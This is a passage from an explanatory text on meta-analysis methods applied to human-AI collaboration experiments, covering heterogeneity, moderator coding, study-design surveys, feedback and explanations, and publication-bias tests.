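$$\hat{\theta}=(1-\lambda)\,y+\lambda\hat{\mu},\qquad \lambda=\frac{s^2}{s^2+\tau^2}$$

With 75 people per arm, *s*² is about 0.027. Under the 2024 values for synergy, the company should give its own result 98% of the weight and the pooled average 2%. With ten people per arm, its own result should still get 86%. This weight has the same formula as I², so I² is roughly the weight a typical study should get relative to the average of all the others.

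### An average near zero in studies of persuasion

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) compares the persuasiveness of people with that of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. In the terms used for human-AI experiments, it compares a person alone with AI alone. It includes 12 effect sizes from seven eligible studies with 17,422 participants. In some studies participants talked with the persuader, for instance about politics or quiz answers, while in others they read a single message on a topic such as vaccination. The search ended in May 2025, so the newest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

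The pooled difference was g = 0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09, and I² was 76%. An average this close to zero could mean that LLMs and people are equally persuasive everywhere, or that LLMs are more persuasive in some settings and less in others, and the differences cancel out. Higgins and colleagues point out that the usual test of the average can't distinguish these two cases. The I² of 76% favours the second, because if there were no difference anywhere, the results would vary only by chance and I² would tend to be near zero.

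The differences are probably small, however. The published I² and sample sizes imply a tau of about 0.10 and a prediction interval from about −0.21 to 0.26. LLMs and people would then differ by more than 0.1, in either direction, in about a third of similar comparisons. Tau was larger in the fibromyalgia trials, at 0.18, although I² was only 45%. The persuasion studies have a high I² partly because three of the comparisons had about 4,000 participants each, which left little sampling error.

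Hölbling and colleagues write that they calculated the confidence interval "to quantify the expected range of true effects", but a prediction interval measures that range, and here it is about three times as wide. They also have only weak evidence for their conclusion that an LLM's success depends strongly on how people deploy it. The model, conversation format and topic had no significant effects when tested separately. Together they explained 82% of the variation between studies, but that analysis fitted six coefficients to 12 effect sizes, and the researchers warn that it may be overfitted. It also made GPT-3 models appear more persuasive than GPT-4 models, which is hard to believe. The variation is good evidence that LLMs and people differ in persuasiveness in some settings, but it doesn't show which ones.

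### Sentences a synthesis may and may not write

The examples use the 2024 results for synergy, except for the last row, which uses the persuasion results.

| A synthesis may write | It may not write | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "In these experiments, people with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone." | "Combining people and AI makes performance worse." | About 42% of the true effects are probably positive. |
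| "We estimate the average effect to be between −0.39 and −0.07." | "The effect of combining people and AI is between −0.39 and −0.07." | The confidence interval covers only the average. |
| "In a new, similar comparison, the true effect would probably be between −2.4 and 1.9." | "A new project should expect a small loss." | A large loss or a large gain is also quite possible. |
| "Sampling error accounts for about 2% of the observed variation." | "I² is 97.7%, so the effects differ enormously." | I² is a proportion; tau measures the size of the differences. |
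| "About 42% of comparisons like these would show synergy, if true effects follow a bell curve." | "About 42% of organisations would achieve synergy." | Nobody sampled organisations. |
| "LLMs and people were about equally persuasive on average, but either may have an advantage in a particular setting." | "LLMs and people are equally persuasive." | Differences in opposite directions can average to zero. |

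## Coding tasks and outcomes for moderator analysis

Results vary widely across human-AI experiments, so reviewers look for study features that explain the differences. They first have to describe every experiment in the same terms, even if one had doctors reading scans with a neural network and another had students inventing toys with a chatbot. A codebook lists the features to record, the values each can take, and a rule for choosing among them. Coders, who may be people or AI agents, then read each paper and assign the values.

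The codebook for the 2024 synthesis covers eleven features, eight of which Vaccaro and colleagues registered before the analysis. Some, such as the year of publication, need almost no judgement, but others need quite a lot. Coders had to decide whether a task called for an open response, which made it a "creation" task, or for choosing among options or giving a number, which made it a "decision" task. They also had to decide whether the researchers had divided the labour between people and AI in advance.

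### Checking the coders

In double coding, two people classify the same papers independently and then compare their answers. The percentage on which they agree can be misleading when one category is much more common than the other. In the 2024 data, 336 of the 370 effect sizes (91%) come from decision tasks. Two coders who assigned labels at random in those proportions would still agree 83% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ. For two imaginary coders who agree on 90% of the effect sizes, it is

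$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.900-0.833}{1-0.833}\approx 0.40$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each of these coders labelled 34 effect sizes as creation, they would agree on only 15 or 16 of them, so a result for creation tasks could depend heavily on whose labels the reviewers used. (This and the other calculations in this part are illustrations or rough estimates from published figures, except where a source is named.)

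Vaccaro and colleagues give no agreement figure in their account of the 2024 coding. For AutoAnalysis, they had a second agent check the effect sizes from 30 papers, and it found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size. With only 30 papers checked, up to about 10% of all papers could still contain such errors. The researchers report no separate result for the moderator codes, which they say need larger audits.

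Simple arithmetic can also reveal possible mistakes. The supplement to the 2024 synthesis lists 235 effect sizes from experts and 164 from crowdworkers. These add up to 399, but there are only 370 effect sizes in total, so at least 29 would have to come from crowdworkers who were also experts. This is possible, but someone may have swapped the counts for experts and non-experts. A swap could also explain why the group listed as smaller has the narrower confidence interval.

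### Decision tasks and creation tasks

In the 2024 data, average synergy was −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) for decision tasks and 0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) for creation tasks, a significant difference (p = 0.006). The paper reports that decision tasks account for about 85% of effect sizes, but that figure apparently counts only choices among options. Including tasks with numerical answers raises the share to 91%.

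To compare the groups, Vaccaro and colleagues added the task type to their three-level model:

$$g_{ij}=\beta_0+\beta_1x_{ij}+u_{(2)ij}+u_{(3)j}+e_{ij}$$

If *x* is 0 for a decision task and 1 for a creation task, β₀ is −0.27 and β₁ is 0.46. The significant result means β₁ is probably not zero. Synergy in creation tasks is β₀ + β₁, or 0.19 (p = 0.18). The two groups would also differ if decision tasks caused a loss and creation tasks had no effect, so the data don't establish that creation tasks produce synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues attribute the lack of significance to the small number of effect sizes. They may be right, but a small sample can also produce a positive average by chance.

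Task type also explains less than 2% of the estimated variance in true effects, even though the average effects for the 336 decision comparisons and the 34 creation comparisons differ by 0.46. If results vary equally within both groups, about 57% of creation comparisons would show synergy, compared with 40% of decision comparisons.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks suit collaboration because they combine inspiration, which people supply, with routine work that AI can do well, such as filling in the details of a picture. A simpler explanation is that the AI systems in these experiments were worse than people at creation. In creation tasks, the combination beat people alone by 0.52 standard deviations and the AI alone by 1.07, so the AI was roughly half a standard deviation worse than people. In decision tasks, the combination beat people by 0.65 and the AI by only 0.22, so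 the AI was better than people.

Relative performance could account for the whole difference between creation and decision tasks. Synergy was 0.46 where people were better alone and −0.54 where the AI was better alone. These two figures would produce the averages for both task types if people were better in 73% of creation comparisons and 27% of decision comparisons. Those shares imply about 116 comparisons in which people were better, close to the actual 121. This doesn't prove that task type is irrelevant, but anyone could check the shares by counting the cases in the public data.

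Year and AI type may overlap with task type too. Average synergy rose from −0.56 in 2020 papers to 0.11 in 2023 papers. It was −0.59 for shallow models and −0.02 for deep learning. Shallow models are poorly suited to writing or drawing, so creation tasks probably used deep learning more often.

The supplement also has a finer classification, by the kind of answer people gave:

| Answer | Effect sizes | Synergy (g) |
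|---|---|---|
| One of two options | 132 | −0.53 (−0.76 to −0.31) |
| One of several options | 180 | 0.11 (−0.17 to 0.39) |
| A number | 24 | −0.81 (−1.20 to −0.43) |
| Open response | 34 | 0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) |

Results for decisions among several options look much more like those for creation tasks than those for yes-or-no decisions. The advice to avoid combining people and AI for "decisions" would be too broad, since more than half of the decision results come from choices among several options, which show no average loss.

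Vaccaro and colleagues do not report a difference in synergy between the two task types in AutoAnalysis, where the AI's advantage over people was mainly in decision tasks.

### Tasks that are hard to classify

The rule about open responses is easy to apply, but it can separate similar tasks and group different ones together:

| Task | Code under the 2024 rule | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing a bug in a program | Creation | Automated tests can mark the answer right or wrong, as in a decision task |
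| Typing a diagnosis into a text box | Creation | The same case with five diagnoses to choose from would be a decision task |
| Giving the probability of an election result | Decision | The person may spend an hour on research and reasoning to produce one number |

In the diagnosis example, researchers could change the category just by replacing a list with a text box, even though the medical problem would stay the same.

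In 1984, the psychologist Joseph McGrath proposed a different scheme, the task circumplex, for research on groups. It classifies tasks by what the group has to do: generate ideas or plans, choose an answer, negotiate a conflict, or carry out a physical or competitive task. It also separates choices with a demonstrably correct answer from those that depend on preference or consensus. Under this scheme, the diagnosis stays in the same category whether the doctor types it or picks it from a list. Code repair is still difficult to place, because the programmer generates something that has to be correct.

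Hu and colleagues rate each task on many dimensions and use the ratings as coordinates in a "task space" instead of assigning the task to a fixed category, so code repair can be close to both writing and puzzle-solving. This describes tasks better but requires many more ratings. It also gives reviewers many more predictors, and 34 effect sizes from creation tasks are too few to estimate the influence of each.

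Results differ enough across creative tasks to make a single creation category questionable. In *Generative AI and Creativity*, Holzner and colleagues compared AI alone with people alone and found almost no average difference (−0.05). But the AI did better by 0.86 on a test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, and people did better by 0.72 on creative writing.

### Deciding which outcomes belong together

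An experiment on brainstorming might measure how creative each person's ideas are and how much the ideas differ from one another. Holzner and colleagues analysed these outcomes separately. With generative AI, people's ideas were more creative by 0.27 but less diverse by 0.86 (0.40 to 1.33). If the researchers had treated both as "creative performance", a simple average of the 21 creativity results and 6 diversity results would have been 0.02, and a reader would have concluded that AI makes no difference to creative work.

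Creativity and diversity also matter to different people. A novelist may care only whether her own story improves, but a company that collects 200 product ideas has fewer distinct ideas to choose from if half of them are alike. An experiment can measure the creativity of a single idea, but it needs a set of ideas to measure diversity.

The evidence on diversity is thin because it comes from only four studies. Removing one outlier reduces the loss of diversity from 0.86 to 0.66, which is still significant. The interval may also be too narrow because researchers often measure diversity by comparing each text with the others in its group. One unusual text then affects several people's scores, so the scores are not independent.

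Most experiments report several measures of the same outcome, and reviewers could choose whichever gives the result they hope for. Holzner and colleagues reduced this risk by fixing an order of preference, with expert ratings before self-ratings and an overall creativity score before scores for originality or novelty. Vaccaro and colleagues kept all the measures and used a model that accounts for the overlap, which preserves more information but gives more influence to experiments with many measures.

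Forgetting to reverse the sign for time or errors can cause two mistakes. If a person takes 50 minutes to write a report, an AI takes 1 minute, and the two together take 20, the combination is 30 minutes faster than the person, which is augmentation, but 19 minutes slower than the AI. Without the reversal, a coder would record the 30-minute saving as a loss. The coder would also use the person instead of the AI as the baseline for synergy, because the person's time is the higher number.

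Even when its sign is coded correctly, time is an awkward measure of synergy. A language model usually finishes in seconds, so almost any human involvement makes the work slower than the AI alone. Reviews that include many time measures will tend to get a more negative average. Vaccaro and colleagues recorded the performance metric for their 2024 synthesis, but the supplement's table of moderator results omits it.

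### What meta-regression can't separate

Experiments that share one feature often share others. In *Generative AI and Creativity*, GPT-3.5 improved people's creativity by 0.59, while the newer GPT-4 made no clear difference. Laypeople gained 0.65, and people from academia or business gained nothing on average. Both gains come from nearly the same results, because all seven results for laypeople used a version of GPT-3.5 and only one other result used that model. Six of the seven come from one paper, *An empirical investigation of the impact of ChatGPT on creativity*. The benefit might depend on the model, the participants or something particular to that paper, and no regression on these data could separate the three.

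The same problem affects the type of data. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, compared people given AI predictions and explanations with people working alone. The gain was 0.72 for text and 0.01 for tables of data. But seven of the eight results for tables come from experiments in which people predicted whether defendants would reoffend or break the terms of their release. The eighth, on predicting income, had a gain of 0.78. The small overall gain for tables may therefore be due to the difficulty of predicting crime rather than of reading tables.

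Another limitation is aggregation bias, which arises when reviewers use study averages to draw conclusions about individuals. In an invented example, 20% of participants in study A are experts. The AI in that study raises novices' accuracy by 4 points and experts' by 2, for an average of 3.6. Study B has 80% experts and a better AI, which raises novices' accuracy by 10 points and experts' by 8, for an average of 8.4. A meta-regression would show larger gains in the study with more experts, although experts gain less than novices in both. Reviewers need separate results for experts and novices from each study to avoid this mistake.

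Many moderator tests also have little power to detect differences. In the 2024 data, synergy was 0.46 higher in experiments with a predetermined division of labour than in those without, the same gap as between creation and decision tasks. The gap between task types was significant, with 34 creation results, but the gap for division of labour was not, with only 4 results. A non-significant moderator may therefore matter as much as a significant one. Vaccaro and colleagues also suspect that some features interact, such as explanations and the type of AI, but they had too few studies to detect this.

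Testing many moderators creates the opposite risk. The 2024 supplement covers twelve, and testing each for synergy and augmentation makes 24 tests. If none of the moderators mattered and the tests were independent, there would still be a 71% chance of at least one significant result. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.002. The task-type result, at p = 0.006, would not be significant. But the correction is strict and task type was among the pre-registered moderators, so the result still deserves some weight. The moderator results in AutoAnalysis are also uncorrected.

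### Do explanations help?

Researchers often add explanations to an AI system's predictions, for example by highlighting the words that led it to label a review as fake. To learn whether explanations help, they need to compare people who see predictions and explanations with people who see only predictions. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) reports an experiment with these two conditions and a third without AI. Predictions tended to help people, but explanations added no specific benefit.

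Comparing the explanation condition only with unaided people would be misleading. Schemmer and colleagues found that people given both predictions and explanations did better than unaided people by 0.59, but better than people given only predictions by just 0.07. Most of the 0.59 therefore probably comes from the predictions.

Reviewers also disagree about what counts as an explanation. Schemmer and colleagues included confidence ratings ("87% sure"), while Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) coded confidence separately. Haag's *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026) included explanations that showed which inputs mattered, similar cases, or what would have changed the prediction.

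| Synthesis | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | With and without explanations, in the same experiments | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | Augmentation with and without explanations, across all experiments | 0.62 and 0.65, no significant difference |
| Haag, 2026 | With and without explanations, in the same experiments | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |
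| AutoAnalysis, 2026 | Augmentation with and without explanations, across all experiments | Larger with explanations (p = 0.002) |

The first three results are consistent. The 2024 figures imply a difference of −0.03, with a rough interval from −0.20 to 0.14, which includes Haag's estimate. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, an effect of 0.09 is less than one point. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, Haag found an effect of only 0.05, which was not significant. But Schemmer and colleagues calculated a wide prediction interval, from −0.59 to 0.74, so explanations may help or harm in a particular setting. Haag found no evidence that the kind of explanation accounts for this variation.

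The AutoAnalysis result could mean that explanations from generative AI are more useful. A chatbot can explain its answer in ordinary language, which a person may find easier to check than highlighted words. But the experiments with explanations may differ in other ways. If more of them used decision tasks, where the AI had its largest advantage over people, augmentation would be larger even if nobody read the explanations. The within-experiment comparisons by Schemmer and colleagues and Haag avoid this problem, so they are better evidence, though mostly about older AI. The AutoAnalysis result is a reason to run similar experiments with generative AI, but it isn't yet enough to expect a large benefit.

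### Does dividing the work help?

The three 2024 experiments with a predetermined division of labour used very different arrangements. In one, physical therapists reviewed an analysis of each patient and gave feedback to an AI system, which then made the assessment. Accuracy was 93%, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. The image-sorting system by Hemmer and colleagues also outperformed both people and AI alone. In the third experiment, people edited AI-written summaries, and the combination did not outperform both.

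Three experiments were too few to establish an average benefit from dividing tasks, but Vaccaro and colleagues recommended research on it because synergy requires each partner to do the parts it is better at. Consistent with that recommendation, AutoAnalysis (2026) found that experiments with some division of labour had higher synergy (p = 0.031) and augmentation (p = 0.005).

The synergy result is fairly weak. It would not remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for even two tests, and it comes from the 54 experiments that tested the AI alone. The direction of the augmentation result has also changed. In 2024, the estimate was 0.16 with a division of labour and 0.64 without, although the 0.16 was very imprecise.

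The division-of-labor category may also have shifted. In 2024, coders looked for a division fixed in advance, whereas the AutoAnalysis paper describes "some division of labor", for example when people and AI handle different subtasks. People now commonly edit drafts written by a chatbot, so two coders could easily disagree about whether that counts. Researchers may also be more likely to divide the work when they know that people and AI are good at different parts of it. In that case, the task rather than the division could explain the better results.

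## Which experiments exist: surveys of study designs

Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 synthesis divided the work between people and AI in advance, so reviewers could learn little about that design from the pooled data. A design-space survey shows where such gaps are. Reviewers collect experiments much as they would for a meta-analysis, but count the designs instead of averaging the results. For each experiment, they record the task, the AI model, the kind of help people received, the participants and the measures.

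A survey can include studies that a meta-analysis has to leave out, such as those that report no standard deviations or measure only trust. Unlike a pooled estimate, it can also reveal designs that researchers have hardly tried, but counting designs can't show which of them work.

### Decision experiments up to 2021

Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, surveyed experiments in which AI helped people make decisions. They searched the 2018–2021 proceedings of leading conferences on human-computer interaction and language technology, then followed citations in both directions. They found more than 130 papers and kept more than 80. One of the five researchers recorded each paper's features, and all five then discussed how to group them until they agreed. The size of the survey is uncertain, since the abstract mentions over 100 papers and Berger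 and colleagues put the number at 124.

The survey lists the papers that used each design. Counting those lists gives the following totals, in which one paper can appear several times:

| Design | Papers |
|---|---|
| Shallow model | 36 |
| Deep learning model | 20 |
| Wizard-of-Oz set-up | 11 |
| Task: predicting reoffending or bail outcomes | 11 |
| Task: deciding on job promotions | 1 |
| AI shows which inputs mattered for its prediction | 30 |
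| People decide before they see the AI's answer | 7 |
| People train with the AI before the main task | 5 |
| People learn afterwards whether they or the AI were right | 6 |

Lai and colleagues think researchers often choose a task because a dataset is available. Two public datasets on defendants made crime prediction popular, while hiring received little attention despite public concern about AI in that field. This can distort a meta-analysis. The tiny gain that Schemmer and colleagues found for tables of data came mostly from studies of crime prediction, so it may partly reflect which datasets were available.

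The survey also separates *emulation* tasks, where human judgement determines the right answer, from *discovery* tasks, where events outside human judgement determine it. Labelling what is in a photograph is an emulation task, and predicting whether a defendant will reoffend is a discovery task. People set the upper limit for accuracy in emulation tasks, but they do hardly better than guessing in some discovery tasks, such as spotting deceptive reviews. Most of the experiments used discovery tasks, because people have more to gain from AI in them.

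That is a sensible reason for choosing a task, but the choice also affects average synergy. An AI system is more likely to outperform people on tasks they find hard, and in the 2024 data synergy was negative when the AI was better than the human. Lai and colleagues caution that results from tasks people find difficult may not apply to tasks where people outperform the AI. They add that few researchers justify their choice of task or explain how far their results should generalise.

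Many of the tasks required expertise, but experts rarely took part, and that may not have changed much. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of 22 studies of how people rely on AI, found that 20 used laypeople or crowdworkers and 45% used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise.

### Healthcare and generative AI

The survey by Lai and colleagues covers only studies from before ChatGPT's release and excludes co-creation, so it misses much of what people now do with AI. More recent reviews cover parts of this area. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest for healthcare. It is a scoping review, which means it maps the research without estimating an average effect. The team searched for studies published between January 2015 and October 2025 and kept 140 of 17,463 records. Two reviewers independently screened every record,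 and the team extracted the data twice.

| Type of task | Studies | Positive results |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 88 | 75 |
| Treatment decisions and planning | 26 | 23 |
| Screening and triage | 20 | 17 |
| Administration and documentation | 11 | 9 |

The rows add up to more than 140 because some studies covered several types. Positive results were reported in 121 studies (86%), but Strong and colleagues warn against treating this as an estimate of how well people and AI work together. "Positive" could mean better accuracy, faster work or greater acceptance by users, so a study in which doctors liked a tool counts as much as one in which they missed fewer tumours. The count also gives small and large studies the same weight. It is mostly based on improvement over people alone, so it can't be used to tell whether the AI would have done better by itself.

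A meta-analysis of augmentation would have to leave out many of these studies, because only 86 of the 140 compared people with and without AI (the paper also gives 87). For diagnosis, 67 studies made this comparison, and 36 of those (54%) also tested the AI alone, compared with 12% of the experiments in AutoAnalysis. One likely reason is that researchers can score an AI's diagnosis against a reference standard, while human raters have to score a business plan or a story.

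The review also shows that researchers rarely measure what happens to patients. Of the 26 studies on treatment, four used outcomes such as complications or deaths. Another 53 studies examined explanations or displays of uncertainty. Of these, 38 reported clearer output or more accurate diagnoses, but 22 also found that some formats added mental effort or made people rely on the AI too much. Strong and colleagues did not plan a meta-analysis, and they advise future reviewers to group results by task instead of combining them all.

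There is less evidence on large language models (LLMs) in medicine. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled results, but had only three results for time. The average difference was 0.4 minutes, with an interval from −4.2 to 5.0, so the tools could have saved or added several minutes. Documentation quality improved, but factual error rates were still around 26–36%. People with an LLM did not always outperform the LLM alone in studies that tested people alone, the LLM alone and the two together.

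AutoAnalysis is the largest collection of experiments on generative AI outside medicine. Researchers could use its codes to survey the designs of 451 experiments, once larger audits have checked the codes.

### Feedback and explanations in the 2024 data

Berger and colleagues surveyed the designs of the 74 papers in the 2024 synthesis, then tested whether the designs were associated with synergy. They wanted to know whether participants had a chance to learn when to trust the AI. Two people coded each paper independently, and Berger settled any disagreements.

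| Feature | Effect sizes (of 370) |
|---|---|
| No outcome feedback | 272 |
| No practice trials | 215 |
| Only one session | 332 |
| Laboratory or online setting | 370 |
| People see the AI's output while deciding | 236 |
| People decide first and can then revise | 114 |

The median number of trials was 30, but at least a quarter of the effect sizes came from conditions with 100 or more. Only 10 of the 74 papers had conditions with outcome feedback (usually the correct answer after every case), and none of the experiments varied the feedback.

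The researchers then estimated synergy with and without feedback, and looked separately at systems that explained their answers. The brackets show 95% credible intervals.

| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All results | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Results with AI explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

Among results with explanations, the estimated difference between feedback and no feedback was 0.60 (0 to 0.94). The data were 21 times as likely if feedback mattered as if it didn't (a Bayes factor of 21). Among results without explanations, the Bayes factor was 0.59, which slightly favors no difference. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can use feedback to check how reliable the AI is. Someone who sees that the AI is usually wrong when it cites a certain feature can learn to ignore the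 AI in those cases.

They also examined three datasets that recorded individual trials. Participants learned to side with a more accurate AI only when they had informative signals. This is more direct evidence of learning than a comparison of averages. However, following a more accurate AI more often can only bring people up to the AI's level. To do better than the AI, they also have to learn which cases it gets wrong.

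### Does the literature underestimate synergy?

The central conclusion of *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026), a press release on the German science news service idw, is that "The potential of human–AI collaboration is underestimated." Berger and colleagues are more cautious in the paper itself, where they call the overall evidence on feedback tentative and write that causal conclusions require experiments that vary the feedback.

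The positive estimate of 0.30 is based on 24 effect sizes from very few studies. According to the supplement, only four of the ten feedback papers included explanations. The interval includes zero, so the estimate doesn't establish synergy even for this group. The effect sizes listed in the supplement add up to 68, while the analysis used 98, so the list is either incomplete or wrong.

Chance could produce a difference as large as the overall one. Comparing all results with and without feedback gave an estimated difference of 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69). The feedback papers covered 14 tasks. Suppose that someone picked 14 of the 106 experiments at random and compared their average synergy with that of the rest. True effects vary so much between experiments that the two averages would differ by at least 0.34 about one time in five. (This is a rough calculation from the 2024 variance estimates, cruder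 than the researchers' own model.)

The feedback studies were also unusual in other ways. More than half of the effect sizes in the supplement's list come from the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, who chose tasks on which people and AI were about equally accurate, which makes synergy easier to achieve with or without feedback. Berger and colleagues repeated their analysis twelve times, each time adding one moderator from the 2024 synthesis, and the direction of the effects never changed. This is reassuring, but several differences could still be acting together, and ten papers are too few to adjust for many at once.

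If explanations and feedback work together, adding explanations should help people who already receive feedback. According to the supplement, all four papers with both features tested people with and without explanations, but two of them give this idea little support. Explanations added no specific benefit in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, and in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues they made people more likely to accept the AI's answers, even wrong ones. The participants may have needed more practice to learn from the feedback how to use explanations well.

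Whether the literature "underestimates" synergy also depends on the kind of work the experiments are meant to represent. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether a forecast was right, but a judge who keeps a defendant in jail never learns whether that person would have reoffended if released. For work like the judge's, experiments without feedback may be more realistic. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that noisy or delayed feedback makes learning harder.

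The re-analysis therefore gives a good reason to test feedback, but doesn't show that the 2024 average is too low. A direct test would randomly assign people to receive feedback, explanations, both or neither. It could then measure everyone's performance on new cases without feedback, since an organisation that already knew the right answers would have little need for judgement from a person or an AI.

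### How the choice of designs shapes the average

Even if feedback turns out to matter less than Berger and colleagues hope, they are right that the average depends on which designs researchers chose. If their two overall estimates were accurate, average synergy would be zero if 59% of comparisons included feedback instead of 26%. (This is a simple weighted average, not a published result.)

The random-effects model strengthens this dependence. It weights large and small experiments almost equally in the 2024 synergy data, so a popular design affects the pooled result roughly in proportion to the number of experiments that use it.

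Their choices don't all push the average in the same direction:

| Choice by researchers | Likely effect on average synergy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that people find hard | Lower | The AI is more often the better partner |
| Laypeople instead of experts | Probably lower | Experts are more likely to outperform the AI |
| No outcome feedback | Lower, if feedback helps | People have less chance to learn when the AI is wrong |
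| People and AI about equally accurate | Higher | The better partner is easier to beat |
| One short session | Unclear | People have less time to learn, but also less time to become careless |

The last row is uncertain because a longer experiment, with its many similar decisions, may make people complacent. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023) raise this possibility in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* and ask whether it contributes to the over-reliance that researchers observe. Jessica Hullman and colleagues, whom Berger and colleagues cite, point out another design problem, which is that in some experiments even a perfectly rational participant couldn't have identified the correct answer.

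Adding more experiments of the same kind would narrow the confidence interval without correcting any of this. Reviewers can partly adjust by estimating effects separately for each design and weighting the estimates to match the setting they care about. For a hospital whose doctors get regular feedback, they would give more weight to experiments with feedback. But they can't reweight designs nobody has tested, and all 370 effect sizes in the 2024 data come from artificial settings.

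## Publication bias and small-study effects

Reviewers can only pool the results they can find. If researchers publish the experiments in which AI helped and abandon the others, the pooled average will be too high. Reviewers usually look for this publication bias indirectly, by checking whether smaller experiments report larger effects, a pattern known as a small-study effect.

### Why small experiments may report larger effects

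Suppose that an AI assistant truly improves people's scores by g = 0.2, and that journals accept only statistically significant improvements. With 25 people per arm, a result has to reach about 0.56 to be significant, so every published experiment of that size reports at least 2.8 times the true benefit. With 1,000 people per arm, a result only has to reach 0.09, so journals publish nearly all of these experiments and their average is about right. (The calculations in this part are illustrations or rough estimates, except where a source is named.)

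Selective reporting can have the same effect within a published paper. A team might measure accuracy, speed and quality but report only the one that improved, or try several analyses until one is significant, which is known as *p-hacking*. The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues left out results when a paper lacked the necessary statistics and its authors didn't supply them. If researchers tend to omit the details of disappointing results, these exclusions also raise the average.

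Small experiments can also have larger effects for reasons other than publication bias. Within-person designs need fewer participants, and in the 2024 data they showed more augmentation than between-person designs. Crowdworkers are cheap to recruit in large numbers, and Vaccaro and colleagues found in AutoAnalysis that crowdworkers benefited less from AI than other participants (p < 0.001). Either pattern could produce a small-study effect even if researchers published every result.

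### What the tests found

A funnel plot shows each effect size against its standard error, with the most precise results at the top. Results from small experiments scatter more widely, so without bias the points form a roughly symmetrical upside-down funnel. If small experiments with poor results are missing, one of the bottom corners has a gap. Vaccaro and colleagues also marked which results were statistically significant, because a gap among the non-significant ones points to publication bias more than to other causes.

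Egger's regression tests for asymmetry by fitting a line through these points:

$$g_i = b_0 + b_1 \, SE_i + e_i$$

If effect size is unrelated to precision, the slope *b*₁ is zero. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues also used a rank correlation test, which checks whether effect sizes and their sampling variances tend to rise together. For AutoAnalysis, they used trim-and-fill, which estimates how many results are missing from one side of the funnel plot.

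| Estimate | Egger's regression | Other test |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, 2024 | Slope 1.96 (0.76 to 3.16), p = 0.002 | Rank correlation 0.19, p < 0.001 |
| Synergy, 2024 | Slope −0.67 (−2.39 to 1.04), p = 0.438 | Rank correlation 0.05, p = 0.121 |
| Augmentation, AutoAnalysis | p < 0.001 | Trim-and-fill adds no experiments |
| Synergy, AutoAnalysis | p = 0.098 | Trim-and-fill adds no experiments |

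A slope of 1.96 means reported augmentation is, on average, 0.39 higher in an experiment with a standard error of 0.3 than in one with a standard error of 0.1. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that asymmetry appears for augmentation but not for synergy because researchers and journals are mostly interested in whether people perform better with AI than alone.

The tests on augmentation in AutoAnalysis test for different patterns, which is why their results seem to contradict each other. Trim-and-fill assumes that the missing results are the most extreme ones on one side. It ranks results by their distance from the average. If too many of the most distant ones lie on one side, it removes them, recalculates the average and repeats until the rest are balanced. It then restores the removed results and adds a mirror image of each.

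Suppose that half of the experiments are small, with an average effect of 0.8, and half are large, with an average of 0.4. True effects within each group have a standard deviation of 0.6. A random-effects model weights the groups almost equally, so the overall average is about 0.6, with results spread evenly around it. Trim-and-fill would add no experiments, even though the average effect is twice as large in the small ones. So when effects vary as much as they do in AutoAnalysis, a trim-and-fill test that adds no experiments is weak evidence against bias. Vaccaro and colleagues also say that trim-and-fill can't fully resolve their concern about small-study effects.

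### False alarms with Hedges' g

Egger's regression can also show asymmetry when there is no bias, because the standard error of g depends partly on g itself. With 25 people per arm, the standard error is 0.28 if g is 0 and 0.35 if g is 2. When the average effect is positive, experiments with larger effects therefore tend to have larger standard errors, even with the same number of participants.

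The artefact could account for part of the asymmetry that Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024, but probably not all of it. If journals published everything and true augmentation had the average and variance they estimated, Egger's slope would be about 1.0 when half of the experiments had 15 people per arm and half had 60. That is about half of the 1.96 they found. If the larger experiments had 240 people per arm instead, the slope would be about 0.4.

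Average synergy is negative, so the artefact produces a negative slope. With studies of 15 and 60 people per arm, the slope would be about −0.8 without any bias, close to the −0.67 in the 2024 data. A slope of zero could therefore indicate a bias towards gains that cancels out the artefact.

The remedy is to regress g on a measure of sample size, such as √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂), where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of people in the two arms. This removes the artefact because the number of participants doesn't depend on the size of the estimated effect. A related method, MAIVE (meta-analysis instrumental variable estimation), predicts each study's variance from its sample size and uses the predicted variances to correct for bias. *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (Luskova, Buliskeria and colleagues, 2026) uses MAIVE partly because standardized effects are mechanically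 linked to their standard errors. Neither human-AI paper reports a test based on sample size, although the researchers extracted the number of participants for every arm.

### Methods that correct the average

Vaccaro and colleagues did not correct the 2024 estimates. They wanted to preserve the original data and warned that many correction methods can overcorrect.

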